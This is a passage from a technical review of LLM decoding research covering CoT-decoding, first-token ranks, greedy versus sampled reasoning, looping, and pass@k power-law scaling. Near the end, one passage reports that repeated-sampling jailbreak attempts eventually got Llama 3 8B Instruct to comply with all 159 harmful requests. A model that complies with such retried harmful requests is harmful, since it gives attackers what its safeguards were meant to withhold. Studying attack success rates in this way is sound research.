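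There is less evidence from programming. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) uses CoT-decoding as one part of a larger system. Replacing it with a single greedy reasoning path lowered the results of DeepSeekCoder-6.7B-Base by a relative 5.5% on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and 9% on MHPP, a harder set. These drops are much smaller than the gains on GSM8K, which fits the narrower claim because the greedy path here also included reasoning.

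Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, report a 48.8% improvement in pass@2 on HumanEval with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. But they sampled each branch at temperature 0.4 instead of continuing greedily, so the improvement may not come from the choice of first token.

All these reruns used models released in 2023 or 2024. The original effect is likely to be smaller in newer models, because their greedy paths already contain the reasoning steps that CoT-decoding had to search for. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) notes that modern instruction-tuned models consistently write out steps even if the prompt does not ask for them.

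In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) measured how much the first token matters for correctness by forcing each of the 20 most probable first tokens in turn and sampling the rest of the path as usual. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the most probable first token (rank 0) had an average probability of 0.653, about 50,000 times that of the 20th (rank 19). Yet paths from rank 0 were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 85.4% for paths from rank 19. Most of these tokens are openers such as "First", "Let" or "To", and almost any of them can begin a worked solution.

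Kim and No found that accuracy was also fairly flat across first tokens in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model. In the base version, accuracy fell as the first tokens became less likely. On average, then, the most likely first token was a good place to start, unlike in the glasses problem. But the model may still solve some problems from a low-ranked first token that it gets wrong from the top one.

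Different first tokens still produce different solutions. Kim and No removed the first token from each output and found that the remaining texts varied more in meaning when the first tokens had been spread evenly over the top 20 than when they had been sampled normally. They also used this variety in reinforcement learning, spreading the training attempts at each problem over several first tokens. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average pass@1 on four mathematics tests to 43.8%, compared with 37.6% for the same training without the change. Much of the gain comes from three small tests, on each of which the model solved two to four more problems. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the score rose from 72.0% to 73.6%.

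In reasoning models, the first token can strongly affect the length of a path while changing its accuracy only a little. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Paths that open with "Okay" or "Alright" tend to be much longer than those that open with "First" or "To". They took the first 200 tokens of GSM8K paths that opened with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced only the first token with "To", and let the model continue. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the average length of the remaining reasoning fell from 1,461 tokens to 419, while accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.3%.

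## How are correct and incorrect paths spread over branch ranks?

When the greedy path is wrong, a correct path might start from the second most likely first token or from one much further down the list. The token's rank affects how hard the path is to find. A search that tries first tokens in order reaches rank 8 on its ninth run, while random sampling may almost never pick that token. Luo and colleagues measured how often the path at each rank is right. Their results are in an appendix to their paper on GCoT-decoding, which extends CoT-decoding to questions with free-form answers.

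### Correct paths after a greedy failure

They analysed the paths that CoT-decoding produces from ranks 1 to 9 on 100 GSM8K questions where the rank 0 path was wrong. For each rank, they counted right and wrong paths and averaged the confidence of each group.

| Rank of first token | Correct paths per 100 | Mean confidence, correct | Mean confidence, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
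| 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 23 | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 28 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 35 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 68 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 44 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

Correct paths are rare just below the greedy choice. Only 5% of the paths at ranks 1 and 2 were right, compared with 44% at ranks 6 to 9. The rank 8 path alone was right for 68% of the questions that greedy decoding got wrong, so at least 68% of those questions had a correct path within the top ten first tokens. The full share could be as high as 100%, because the table does not show whether the correct paths at different ranks were for the same questions.

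Luo and colleagues attribute the pattern to clusters of similar paths. When the most likely first token leads to a wrong answer, the next few most likely tokens tend to lead to nearly the same wording, the same intermediate steps and the same mistake. The glasses problem fits this explanation, since its three top-ranked paths all gave the same wrong answer.

A wrong start is also hard to correct. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) compared the answer implied by a reasoning model's first step with its final answer. When the first step implied a wrong answer, final accuracy was 40% lower on average, with a larger drop on difficult questions (43%) than on easy ones (33%). A reasoning step is much longer than a token, but the result helps explain why paths with similar beginnings often fail in similar ways.

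The incorrect paths' average confidences of 0.09 to 0.20 suggest that most of them gave an answer without working it out. In Wang and Zhou's examples, direct wrong answers had a confidence below 0.06, while a path with a short but mistaken calculation had 0.902. The gap in average confidence between correct and incorrect paths shrinks from 0.64 at rank 1 to 0.42 at rank 9, so confidence separates the two groups less clearly at the ranks where correct paths are most common.

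### How far to trust the rank table

The appendix does not name the model that produced these paths. The sample is also small. With only 100 questions, a rate of 44% or 68% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the dip from 23% to 18% between ranks 4 and 5 is meaningless. Sampling error doesn't explain the jump from 35% to 68% and back to 44% at ranks 7 to 9, though, and there is no obvious reason why the ninth most likely token should be so much better than its neighbours. In a preprint of the same paper, Luo and colleagues printed only ranks 1 to 4 and rank 9, which hid this peak.

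A path appears to count as correct if its final answer is right, even if it reached that answer through a mistake. The appendix reports no check of the reasoning.

More seriously, the table does not fit the paper's main results. On the whole GSM8K test, greedy decoding solved 10.5% to 17.9% of the problems with the three models that Luo and colleagues tested. If the rank 8 path solved 68% of the failures, a program that always returned that path would score above 55% with every one of these models. CoT-decoding, which can choose the rank 8 path when that path has the highest confidence, scored only 21.9% to 36.3%.

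The paths may have come from a stronger model, or the 100 questions may have been unusual. The general direction is plausible for base models that tend to answer without working through the problem, because Wang and Zhou also found useful paths at low ranks. The exact percentages and the position of the peak are much less certain.

### Accuracy at a rank is not probability mass

A high accuracy at rank 8 does not mean that a model is likely to produce a correct path from there. Accuracy at a rank says how often a path is right once a program has forced that first token. The probability mass of correct paths also depends on how often the model would choose the token by itself:

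correct mass = Σ p(r) · a(r),

where the sum runs over the ranks r, p(r) is the probability of the first token at that rank, and a(r) is the accuracy of the path that follows it.

The next table combines the accuracies measured by Luo and colleagues with invented first-token probabilities. In this example, the program draws only the first token at random and chooses the rest greedily. Tokens below rank 9 share the remaining probability of 0.033, and all their paths count as wrong.

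| Rank | Invented probability | Accuracy | Contribution to correct mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 8% | 0.0120 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 2% | 0.0016 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 13% | 0.0065 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 23% | 0.0069 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 18% | 0.0036 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 28% | 0.0042 |
| 7 | 0.010 | 35% | 0.0035 |
| 8 | 0.007 | 68% | 0.0048 |
| 9 | 0.005 | 44% | 0.0022 |
| Total | 0.967 | | 0.0453 |

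A random draw gives a correct path about 4.5% of the time. Rank 1 contributes the most to this figure, although only 8% of its paths are correct, because the model chooses that token more than 20 times as often as the one at rank 8. If every question had the same 4.5% chance, it would take 15 draws to have an even chance of at least one correct path. A single run that takes the rank 8 token is correct 68% of the time.

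Nobody knows in advance that rank 8 is the one to try, so a fairer comparison gives both methods nine runs. Forcing ranks 1 to 9 in turn finds a correct path for at least 68% of the questions, while nine random draws find one for about 34%. Forcing does better here because it tries each of these ranks once, whereas about 60% of random draws pick rank 0, which always fails in this example.

Real first-token distributions can be even more lopsided. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, Kim and No measured an average probability of 0.000013 for the first token at rank 19. An even chance of picking that token at least once would take about 53,000 draws. Raising the temperature to 2 lifts its probability to about 0.0018, but the chance of seeing it in eight draws is still only 1.4%. The higher temperature also flattens the distribution at every later step, where a bad token can spoil the calculation.

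But in their experiment, missing rank 19 made little difference on average, because paths from rank 0 were usually right. A rarely chosen first token matters when the commonly chosen ones lead to wrong answers. The table from Luo and colleagues covers only such cases, so it can't show that rank 8 is a good starting point in general.

### Averages hide differences between questions

The estimate of 15 draws assumes that every question has the same correct mass, but some have far more than others. With the invented probabilities, a question that only the rank 1 path solves needs 5 draws for an even chance of success, while a question that only the rank 8 path solves needs 99.

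Such differences lower the number of questions a fixed number of draws will solve. Suppose half of the questions have a correct mass of about 9% and the other half have almost none. The average is still 4.5%, but 15 draws find a correct path for only about 38 questions in 100 instead of 50. The extra mass on the easier questions mostly produces more correct paths for questions that are already solved.

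Average accuracy by rank is also a poor guide to whether a low-ranked token solves the problems that rank 0 gets wrong. Kim and No found an accuracy of 87.7% at rank 0 and 85.4% at rank 19. If each first token always led to the same outcome on a given problem, these averages would be consistent with two opposite cases. Rank 19 might solve none of the 12.3% of problems that rank 0 misses, so trying it after a failure would be useless. Or it might solve all of them and fail only on problems that rank 0 gets right (14.6% of the total), so the two paths together would solve every problem.

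Acceptable answers appear at different branch ranks in two examples from Luo and colleagues, so skipping the top ranks would help with the first question and hurt with the second. The first question is what the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite Rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War are instances of. Paths 1, 2 and 3 give "diplomatic initiatives", path 5 gives "international treaty formation", and only path 8 gives "historical wars". The second question is how to classify three Russian buildings. Paths 1, 2 and 3 give acceptable answers about tourist attractions or architecture, while path 5 gives government-owned housing and path 8 gives metaphors in Soviet literature.

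The position of the useful token can vary considerably on factual questions. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open instruction-tuned models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, the first token of the correct answer and let them finish greedily. The questions came from three English trivia and search-query collections. When the answer had at least two tokens, this hint corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

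The hint worked about two-thirds of the time when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice (ranks 1 to 4, counting from 0). It worked less than a third of the time when the right token ranked below the top thousand. A search over the top ten first tokens would miss all of these lower-ranked cases, including those where the model could complete the answer once it had the right start.

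These success rates fall with rank, whereas those in the GSM8K table mostly rise, because the two experiments measure different things. Luo and colleagues counted how often the path at a given rank is right, whatever its first token. Sok and colleagues started from the token that begins the right answer and tested whether the model could complete that answer. The first token of a factual answer is often part of a name, so most alternatives at the same rank lead to a wrong name. A mathematics solution can reach the same number from many openings.

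The hint also gives away some information about the answer, so a success does not prove that the model was close to finding it. Sok and colleagues tested for this by replacing the hint with other starts. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong token also lowered it, while a generic opening phrase made no difference. The benefit therefore came from the particular token in the hint, and a search without the answer key would have to find that token. They tried such a search over possible first characters, but it helped little because the models ranked their own wrong starts higher.

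### Spreading the search with Fibonacci numbers

If wrong paths cluster near the top of the list, a search can save runs by skipping some neighbouring positions. GCoT-decoding picks first tokens at ten positions from the Fibonacci sequence: 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and 89. It then continues greedily from each token. Each position is about 1.6 times the previous one, so the paths cover the top of the list closely and the lower part thinly.

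The paper numbers tokens inconsistently. The most likely token is number 1 in the description of the method but rank 0 in the rank table. By the method's numbering, the first five positions would be ranks 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 in the table. If the program instead uses the table's numbering, they are ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, which include the peak but not the greedy path.

Under either numbering, the rank table supports choosing Fibonacci ranks when the search has only a few runs. With the table's numbering, taking five paths per question at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 gives 109 correct paths per 100 questions, compared with 64 for ranks 1 to 5. With the other numbering, the Fibonacci ranks give 68, compared with 46 for ranks 0 to 4.

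The case is weaker with ten runs. A consecutive search visits all of ranks 1 to 9, which together give 239 correct paths per 100 questions. To match this total, the Fibonacci paths at ranks 13, 21, 34, 55 and 89 would have to be right 26% of the time on average, but the table has no data for them. Luo and colleagues also found that accuracy levelled off after about five paths, which suggests that the positions beyond 8 add little.

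Luo and colleagues nevertheless favoured Fibonacci positions with ten first-stage paths in their main experiments. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K. The full method also goes back to uncertain points in a path and groups similar answers, and they kept both steps when they changed how the program chose its paths.

| Method | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCoT-decoding, Fibonacci positions | 18.0% | 21.8% | 41.7% |
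| GCoT-decoding, consecutive positions | 13.1% | 17.5% | – |
| GCoT-decoding, ten samples at temperature 0.7 | 7.8% | 9.4% | – |
| Plain CoT-decoding | 21.9% | 25.4% | 36.3% |

Fibonacci positions added 4.9 points for Mistral-7B and 4.3 points for Gemma-7B. On SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage, they raised the share of responses containing the reference answer from 48.9% to 54.6% for Gemma-7B and from 63.6% to 67.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The rank table gives no reason to expect more correct paths from ten Fibonacci positions than from ten consecutive ones, so part of the gain may come from how the final answer is chosen. GCoT-decoding adds up the confidence of paths with similar answers, so several near-copies of one mistake can outweigh a correct path, and skipping neighbouring positions would leave fewer copies.

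The comparison with ten random samples is weaker evidence of where correct paths lie. For Gemma-7B, those samples scored 9.4% when GCoT-decoding's method chose the answer, while an ordinary majority vote over ten samples scored 17.2% in the same paper. Much of the apparent advantage over sampling could therefore come from choosing poorly among the samples.

Plain CoT-decoding, which tries consecutive ranks, still beat the full GCoT method on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, but not on Llama-3.1-8B. The pattern was the same on MultiArith, where CoT-decoding led by 21 points on Gemma-7B and trailed by 2 on Llama-3.1-8B. Luo and colleagues note that CoT-decoding locates the answer with a rule that works well on arithmetic but not on open questions.

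The results for Gemma-7B suggest that the choice of ranks matters less than how the paths are scored. Plain CoT-decoding and GCoT-decoding with consecutive positions both branch from the top-ranked tokens, but their results differ by 7.9 points. Switching GCoT-decoding from consecutive to Fibonacci positions changes the result by only 4.3 points. Plain CoT-decoding with Fibonacci positions would be the cleanest test of the choice of ranks, but the paper doesn't include it.

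### How well supported is the greedy path?

Besides branching to find alternatives to the greedy path, researchers can sample complete paths and see how many resemble it. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues describe this approach for three reasoning tests: GSM8K, SVAMP (arithmetic word problems with altered wording) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that combine several facts).

They split each sampled chain of thought into steps, turn the steps into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and merge the beginnings of two paths when their vectors are similar enough. The result is a graph that branches wherever the samples take different approaches. The greedy path is one route through this graph.

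Their first measure, the greedy support ratio, divides the probability of the greedy path by that of the most probable sampled path. A ratio near 1 means the two are about equally likely, and a small ratio means the sampled path is much more likely. Joshi and colleagues write that the ratio is often far from 1, but give no distribution of its values. A low ratio would be somewhat surprising for paths of similar length. Each time a sample departs from the greedy choice, it takes a less likely token at that step, so its later tokens must be more probable for the whole path to be more likely than the greedy one. Shorter samples can beat the greedy path more easily because fewer probabilities are multiplied.

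The second measure is the share of sampled paths that have matched the greedy path up to each step. The paper reports it along with the rates of two outcomes. A "collapsed failure" is a question that greedy decoding gets wrong although at least one sampled path is right. A "brittle success" is a question that greedy decoding gets right although fewer than 30% of the samples do. All values are for 16 samples per question, averaged over the three tests.

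| Model | Greedy accuracy | At least one of 16 samples correct | Support for greedy path | Collapsed failures | Brittle successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 67% | 82% | 0.38 | 31% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 62% | 73% | 0.45 | 26% | 33% |
| Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct | 64% | 72% | 0.52 | 21% | 37% |

These numbers are weak evidence, because the table's caption describes them as "simulated". They are also hard to reconcile with each other. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, greedy decoding fails on 33% of the questions, and sampling raises the share solved by 15 points. At least 15 of every 33 greedy failures, or 45%, should therefore have a correct sample. Yet the paper gives a collapsed failure rate of 31%, which it defines as a share of greedy failures. Averaging over three tests could explain some of the difference, but probably not all.

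Even a genuine support value of 0.38 would not mean that the greedy path was a poor choice. If a chain of thought has six steps, and at each step 85% of the samples still on the greedy path stay on it, only 38% follow it to the end. The samples that leave may reach the same answer by another valid method, so a majority vote could still return that answer.

In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, Ma and Liu (2025) tried to test whether a model gives a correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one it produces greedily. They used a single puzzle about when two trains meet, and recorded the log-probabilities of the model's greedy answer and of a reference solution they had written themselves. A higher value for the reference solution would have suggested that greedy decoding had missed a more likely answer.

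Ma and Liu report values for only one model, GPT-4o mini. Its own answer had a log-probability of −32.84 and the reference solution had −52.63, so its own answer was about 400 million times as likely. They saw no sign that greedy decoding had hidden a better answer, but cautioned that the puzzle may have been too easy.

The test had almost no chance of finding one, because the greedy answer was already correct. It therefore compared two correct answers in different words, and a model usually assigns a higher probability to its own wording than to someone else's. The result also depends on the lengths of the two texts, which the paper does not give.

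Ma and Liu also scored the two texts under different prompts. For the reference solution, they showed the model the solution and asked the model to rewrite or verify it. This should make the text much easier to predict than it would be after the question alone, so its log-probability does not measure how likely the model was to find that solution by itself. A useful version of the test would score correct and incorrect paths after the same prompt, using many questions that greedy decoding gets wrong.

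## How many random samples does it take to find a correct path?

The number of random samples needed ranges from one to more than 10,000, depending on the problem. Greedy decoding usually does better than a single random sample when the output is short. It can do much worse on long chains of thought, because many models start repeating themselves and never reach an answer.

### One sample against one greedy answer

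In *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 without truncation on seven chat models. They drew 128 samples per problem for GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On both tests, greedy decoding beat the average sample for every model. The gap ranged from 0.7 points for GPT-4-Turbo on GSM8K to 27 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on HumanEval, where a single bad token can break a program. Very small models also did much worse when sampled. Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct solved 31.7% of GSM8K problems with greedy decoding and 14.3% with an average sample. Sampling did better mainly on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, where it beat greedy decoding for six of the seven models.

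Temperature 1 without truncation is a hard setting for sampling because every unlikely token stays available. With a lower temperature and truncation, the gap between sampled and greedy scores can almost disappear. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) sampled from Qwen2.5-Math models at temperature 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, and every average score was within 1.7 points of the corresponding greedy score.

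The greedy path can also succeed where most samples fail. On one GSM8K question, Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered correctly with greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 samples were wrong. At a success rate of 11%, 6 samples give an even chance of at least one right answer, and 26 samples give a 95% chance.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering*, explain why greedy decoding suits short answers. Suppose a method returns answer a with probability q(a), and that answer is right with probability p(a). The method's expected accuracy is

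Σ q(a) · p(a),

a weighted average of the chances p(a), which can't exceed the largest of them. Always returning the likeliest answer is therefore the best policy whenever that answer is also the one most likely to be right. When the answer is a single token, greedy decoding does exactly this. After a long chain of thought, it may not return the model's likeliest answer at all.

Chen and colleagues compared greedy decoding with six kinds of sampling on questions about images, using three models, three tests and three temperatures. In 24 of the 27 combinations, greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than one standard deviation. They then examined 177 chart questions that greedy decoding got right and top-k sampling got wrong. Of the wrong answers, 2.5% were near-misses with the same meaning as the correct answer, and 43.4% were numbers that were far off.

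Greedy decoding's advantage disappeared with Qwen3-VL-Thinking, a model that writes a chain of thought before answering. On all three tests, its greedy score fell within the range of scores from the six sampling methods. When the researchers sampled the chain of thought and chose only the final answer greedily, scores beat ordinary sampling in 17 of 18 comparisons, though by less than 3 points each time. Randomness in the final answer therefore lowered scores slightly, and removing it did not require a greedy chain of thought.

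Greedy decoding can be far less accurate than sampling when the chain of thought runs to tens of thousands of tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave open reasoning models up to 32,000 tokens per problem. The table shows the share of correct attempts on two sets of competition mathematics problems. The first set comes from AIME and HMMT, and the second combines AIME problems with the hardest level of MATH-500.

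| Decoding method | AIME and HMMT, six models | AIME and MATH-500, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 30.6% | 42.1% |
| Top-p 0.95, temperature 0.6 | 42.4% | 57.2% |
| Top-p 0.95, temperature 1 | 37.5% | 57.1% |
| Top-p 0.95, temperature 1.3 | 27.4% | 39.2% |

Roush and colleagues attribute the low greedy scores to loops, which ended 50% to 61% of the greedy outputs. They call greedy decoding the worst option on both sets, but top-p sampling at temperature 1.3 scored even lower. That setting is too random, because a high temperature flattens the probabilities before the top-p cutoff is applied, which lets many more unlikely tokens through.

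The prompt selection paper found the same contrast between two kinds of model on the same tests. Greedy and sampled scores nearly matched for Qwen2.5-Math, but for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a reasoning model, greedy scores were 12 to 18 points lower. The reasoning model's greedy scores also varied more when the same training was repeated with different random seeds, with a spread of 2.7 to 9.6 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 points for sampling.

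### Why greedy chains of thought loop

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured looping in nine open reasoning models on AIME problems. An output counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 words or word pieces at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. The rate was 76% for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version.

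With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more often on harder problems, in 51% of its attempts compared with 13% on easier ones. It had learned from the outputs of a larger model, QwQ-32B, which looped only 4% of the time. A perfect copy of the larger model would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

They describe two ways such errors produce loops. In the first, the model can't distinguish the correct next step from other candidates, so it divides the probability among them. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the small model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, the best it can learn is to give each of the five a probability of 14% and restating the fact 30%. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact, although the other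 five steps total 70%, and it may make the same choice again at the next step.

The second way, which does not require a hard step, starts when several next steps are equally good and small errors in training make the model slightly prefer one of them. If a similar situation comes up later in the chain of thought, the model tends to favour the same step again. Greedy decoding turns this slight preference into a fixed choice. The more often the text repeats, the more probable another repeat becomes.

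In one example, OpenThinker3-1.5B was solving a probability problem about sorted pairs of letters. It counted the pairings correctly but then kept restating how to form a word from a pair. The researchers gave the text from just before the final loop to QwQ-32B, which continued it with greedy decoding and made substantial progress without looping, so greedy decoding was only part of the cause.

Pipis and colleagues report that most developers of reasoning models recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops, and they cite the pages for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) puts the usual recommendation between 0.6 and 1, citing DeepSeek and OpenAI among others. Roush and colleagues' results support this range, since top-p sampling scored better at 0.6 and 1 than at either extreme.

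A higher temperature gets the model out of loops without fixing their cause. The correct next step still has too little probability, so small models continue to write much longer chains of thought than their teachers. The models in both studies' mathematics tests had at most about 32 billion parameters. Since larger models loop less, greedy decoding may be less of a disadvantage for the largest current models than these tests suggest.

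### Coverage over thousands of samples

Earlier work on AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, found that performance kept improving with up to a million samples per problem. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage systematically across tasks, models and numbers of samples, drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem from models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters.

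Two of their five tasks were word problems from GSM8K and MATH, where a sample counted as correct if its final answer matched the answer key. The other three, which had automatic checkers, were mathematics problems for the proof checker Lean, programming problems from CodeContests, and SWE-bench Lite, in which a model must fix real bugs in software projects. A SWE-bench attempt involves many steps, so they limited that task to 250 attempts per bug.

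| Model | Task | Coverage with fewer samples | Coverage with more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% with 1 | 56% with 250 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 82.9% with 100 | 98.4% with 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% with 1 | 57% with 10,000 |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% with 1 | 7.1% with 10,000 |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% with 1 | 0% with 10,000 |

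With 250 attempts, a weaker model fixed more SWE-bench Lite bugs than the best system at the time, which fixed 43% in one attempt. Repeated sampling was sometimes cheaper too. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39. Given equal computation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered more of the mathematics problems than the 70-billion-parameter version, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests.

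Pythia's zero scores are the clearest case of sampling failing to find a correct path. A model that fails a problem 10,000 times in a row probably has a success rate below 0.03%, since at that rate such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time. Stronger models also left some problems unsolved; Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

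### Why coverage follows a power law

Brown and colleagues found that many of their coverage curves roughly follow the formula

coverage ≈ exp(−a · k^(−b)),

where k is the number of samples, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the model and the task. When coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems is then about a · k^(−b), which is a power law. The fit is not exact, and it was poor for some models on the Lean problems.

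The power law is surprising because the chance that a single problem stays unsolved falls exponentially, which is much faster. After k attempts, that chance is (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate per attempt. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the power law comes from averaging over problems with very different success rates.

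A model could have the same pass@1, 50%, on two hypothetical tests. On the first, its success rate is 50% for every problem. On the second, its success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the average share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is exactly 1/(k + 1).

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, every problem at 50% | Unsolved, rates spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
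| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | practically 0 | 1% |
| 999 | practically 0 | 0.1% |

On the second test, the model soon solves most problems, so further attempts at them are no longer useful. The remaining problems have success rates near zero, and the size of this shrinking group determines how fast coverage rises.

The general case works in the same way. Let f(p) describe how common each success rate p is among the problems. The unsolved share after k attempts is then

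U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. For large k, only very small values of p matter, and for these (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that f(p) is close to C · p^(b−1) when p is near zero, for some constants C and b. Substituting u = kp gives

U(k) ≈ C · k^(−b) · ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du,

where the integral now runs from 0 to infinity. It no longer contains k, so it is just a constant, and the unsolved share falls as k^(−b).

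With k attempts, a model usually solves problems with success rates well above 1/k and misses those with rates well below it, so the unsolved share is about the share of problems with success rates under 1/k. The exponent b measures how rare such hard problems are. If b is 1, ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved, while if b is 0.5, the same reduction takes a hundred times as many attempts.

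Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild assumptions coverage can follow a power law only if the success rates near zero have this shape. They checked the explanation against Brown and colleagues' data from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. With more samples, the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law. The distribution of success rates had the long tail near zero that the theory requires.

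They found the same pattern in jailbreaking, where an attacker tries many versions of a harmful request until a model complies. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the attackers' success rate rose faster than any power law. Attackers eventually got it to comply with all 159 requests, so there was no group of requests that it almost always refused to slow the rise.

### Newer curves and forecasts

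More capable models need fewer samples, and soon only hard problems remain unsolved. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) tested several models with 32 billion parameters on the 2024 AIME. All of them levelled off at 93.3% coverage, or 28 of the 30 problems. One version, which had extra fine-tuning, reached this level with 8 samples, while the others needed 16 to 32. On the hardest level of MATH-500, the models levelled off at 99.2%.

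Training can make each additional sample more useful. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found a power law in k, the number of samples, on HumanEval, with a steeper slope for models trained with more computation. Training on reasoning may be an exception, because its gains in pass@1 often come with losses in pass@k, as *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) notes.

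Coverage also depends on the token limit for each attempt. An attempt that reaches the limit before stating an answer counts as wrong, even though it might have reached a correct one with more tokens. When Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) raised the limit for current reasoning models in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, the models' coverage with 64 samples rose by more than 50 percentage points.

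Drawing 10,000 samples per problem takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict coverage from fewer. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate the distribution of success rates across problems and calculate the coverage curve from it. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage curve. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts coverage at 10,000 samples from dozens to hundreds of samples. Its experiments could not test these predictions for problems with success rates below about 1 in 10,000.

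Such forecasts depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. A problem with a success rate of 0.1% and one with a success rate of zero look almost the same in 16 samples, because the first also yields no correct answer 98% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the model has a 63% chance of solving the first and still no chance of solving the second. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that the overall counts from n samples per problem generally do not determine coverage for more than n samples, even if more problems are added. Drawing more samples for each problem does help.

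Singh and Singh used data from Brown and colleagues to calculate how uncertain estimates of the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 samples would be. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, with 16 samples per problem, the highest share consistent with the data is more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 samples per problem, the possible values differ by only about 3%. These ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar problems, so estimates from a test with 128 problems would be less certain.

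A single problem can also account for most of the coverage curve's rise after the first few dozen samples, as in the released GSM8K data for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model's success rate was above 20% on 126 of the 127 problems, and 30 samples are almost always enough to solve a problem like that. On the remaining problem its success rate was 0.13%, so it needs 533 samples for an even chance of solving it.

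### Right answers from guesses and wrong steps

A correct final answer does not show that the model found a correct reasoning path, because it may have guessed. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem in about 6% of batches of 64 samples and in nearly every batch of 10,000.

Pythia-160M, a tiny model, reached the right answer to 57% of the MATH problems, but no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models saw too little code in training. Guessing may also explain the difference, because many MATH answers are short numbers, while a random program will almost never pass a series of hidden tests.

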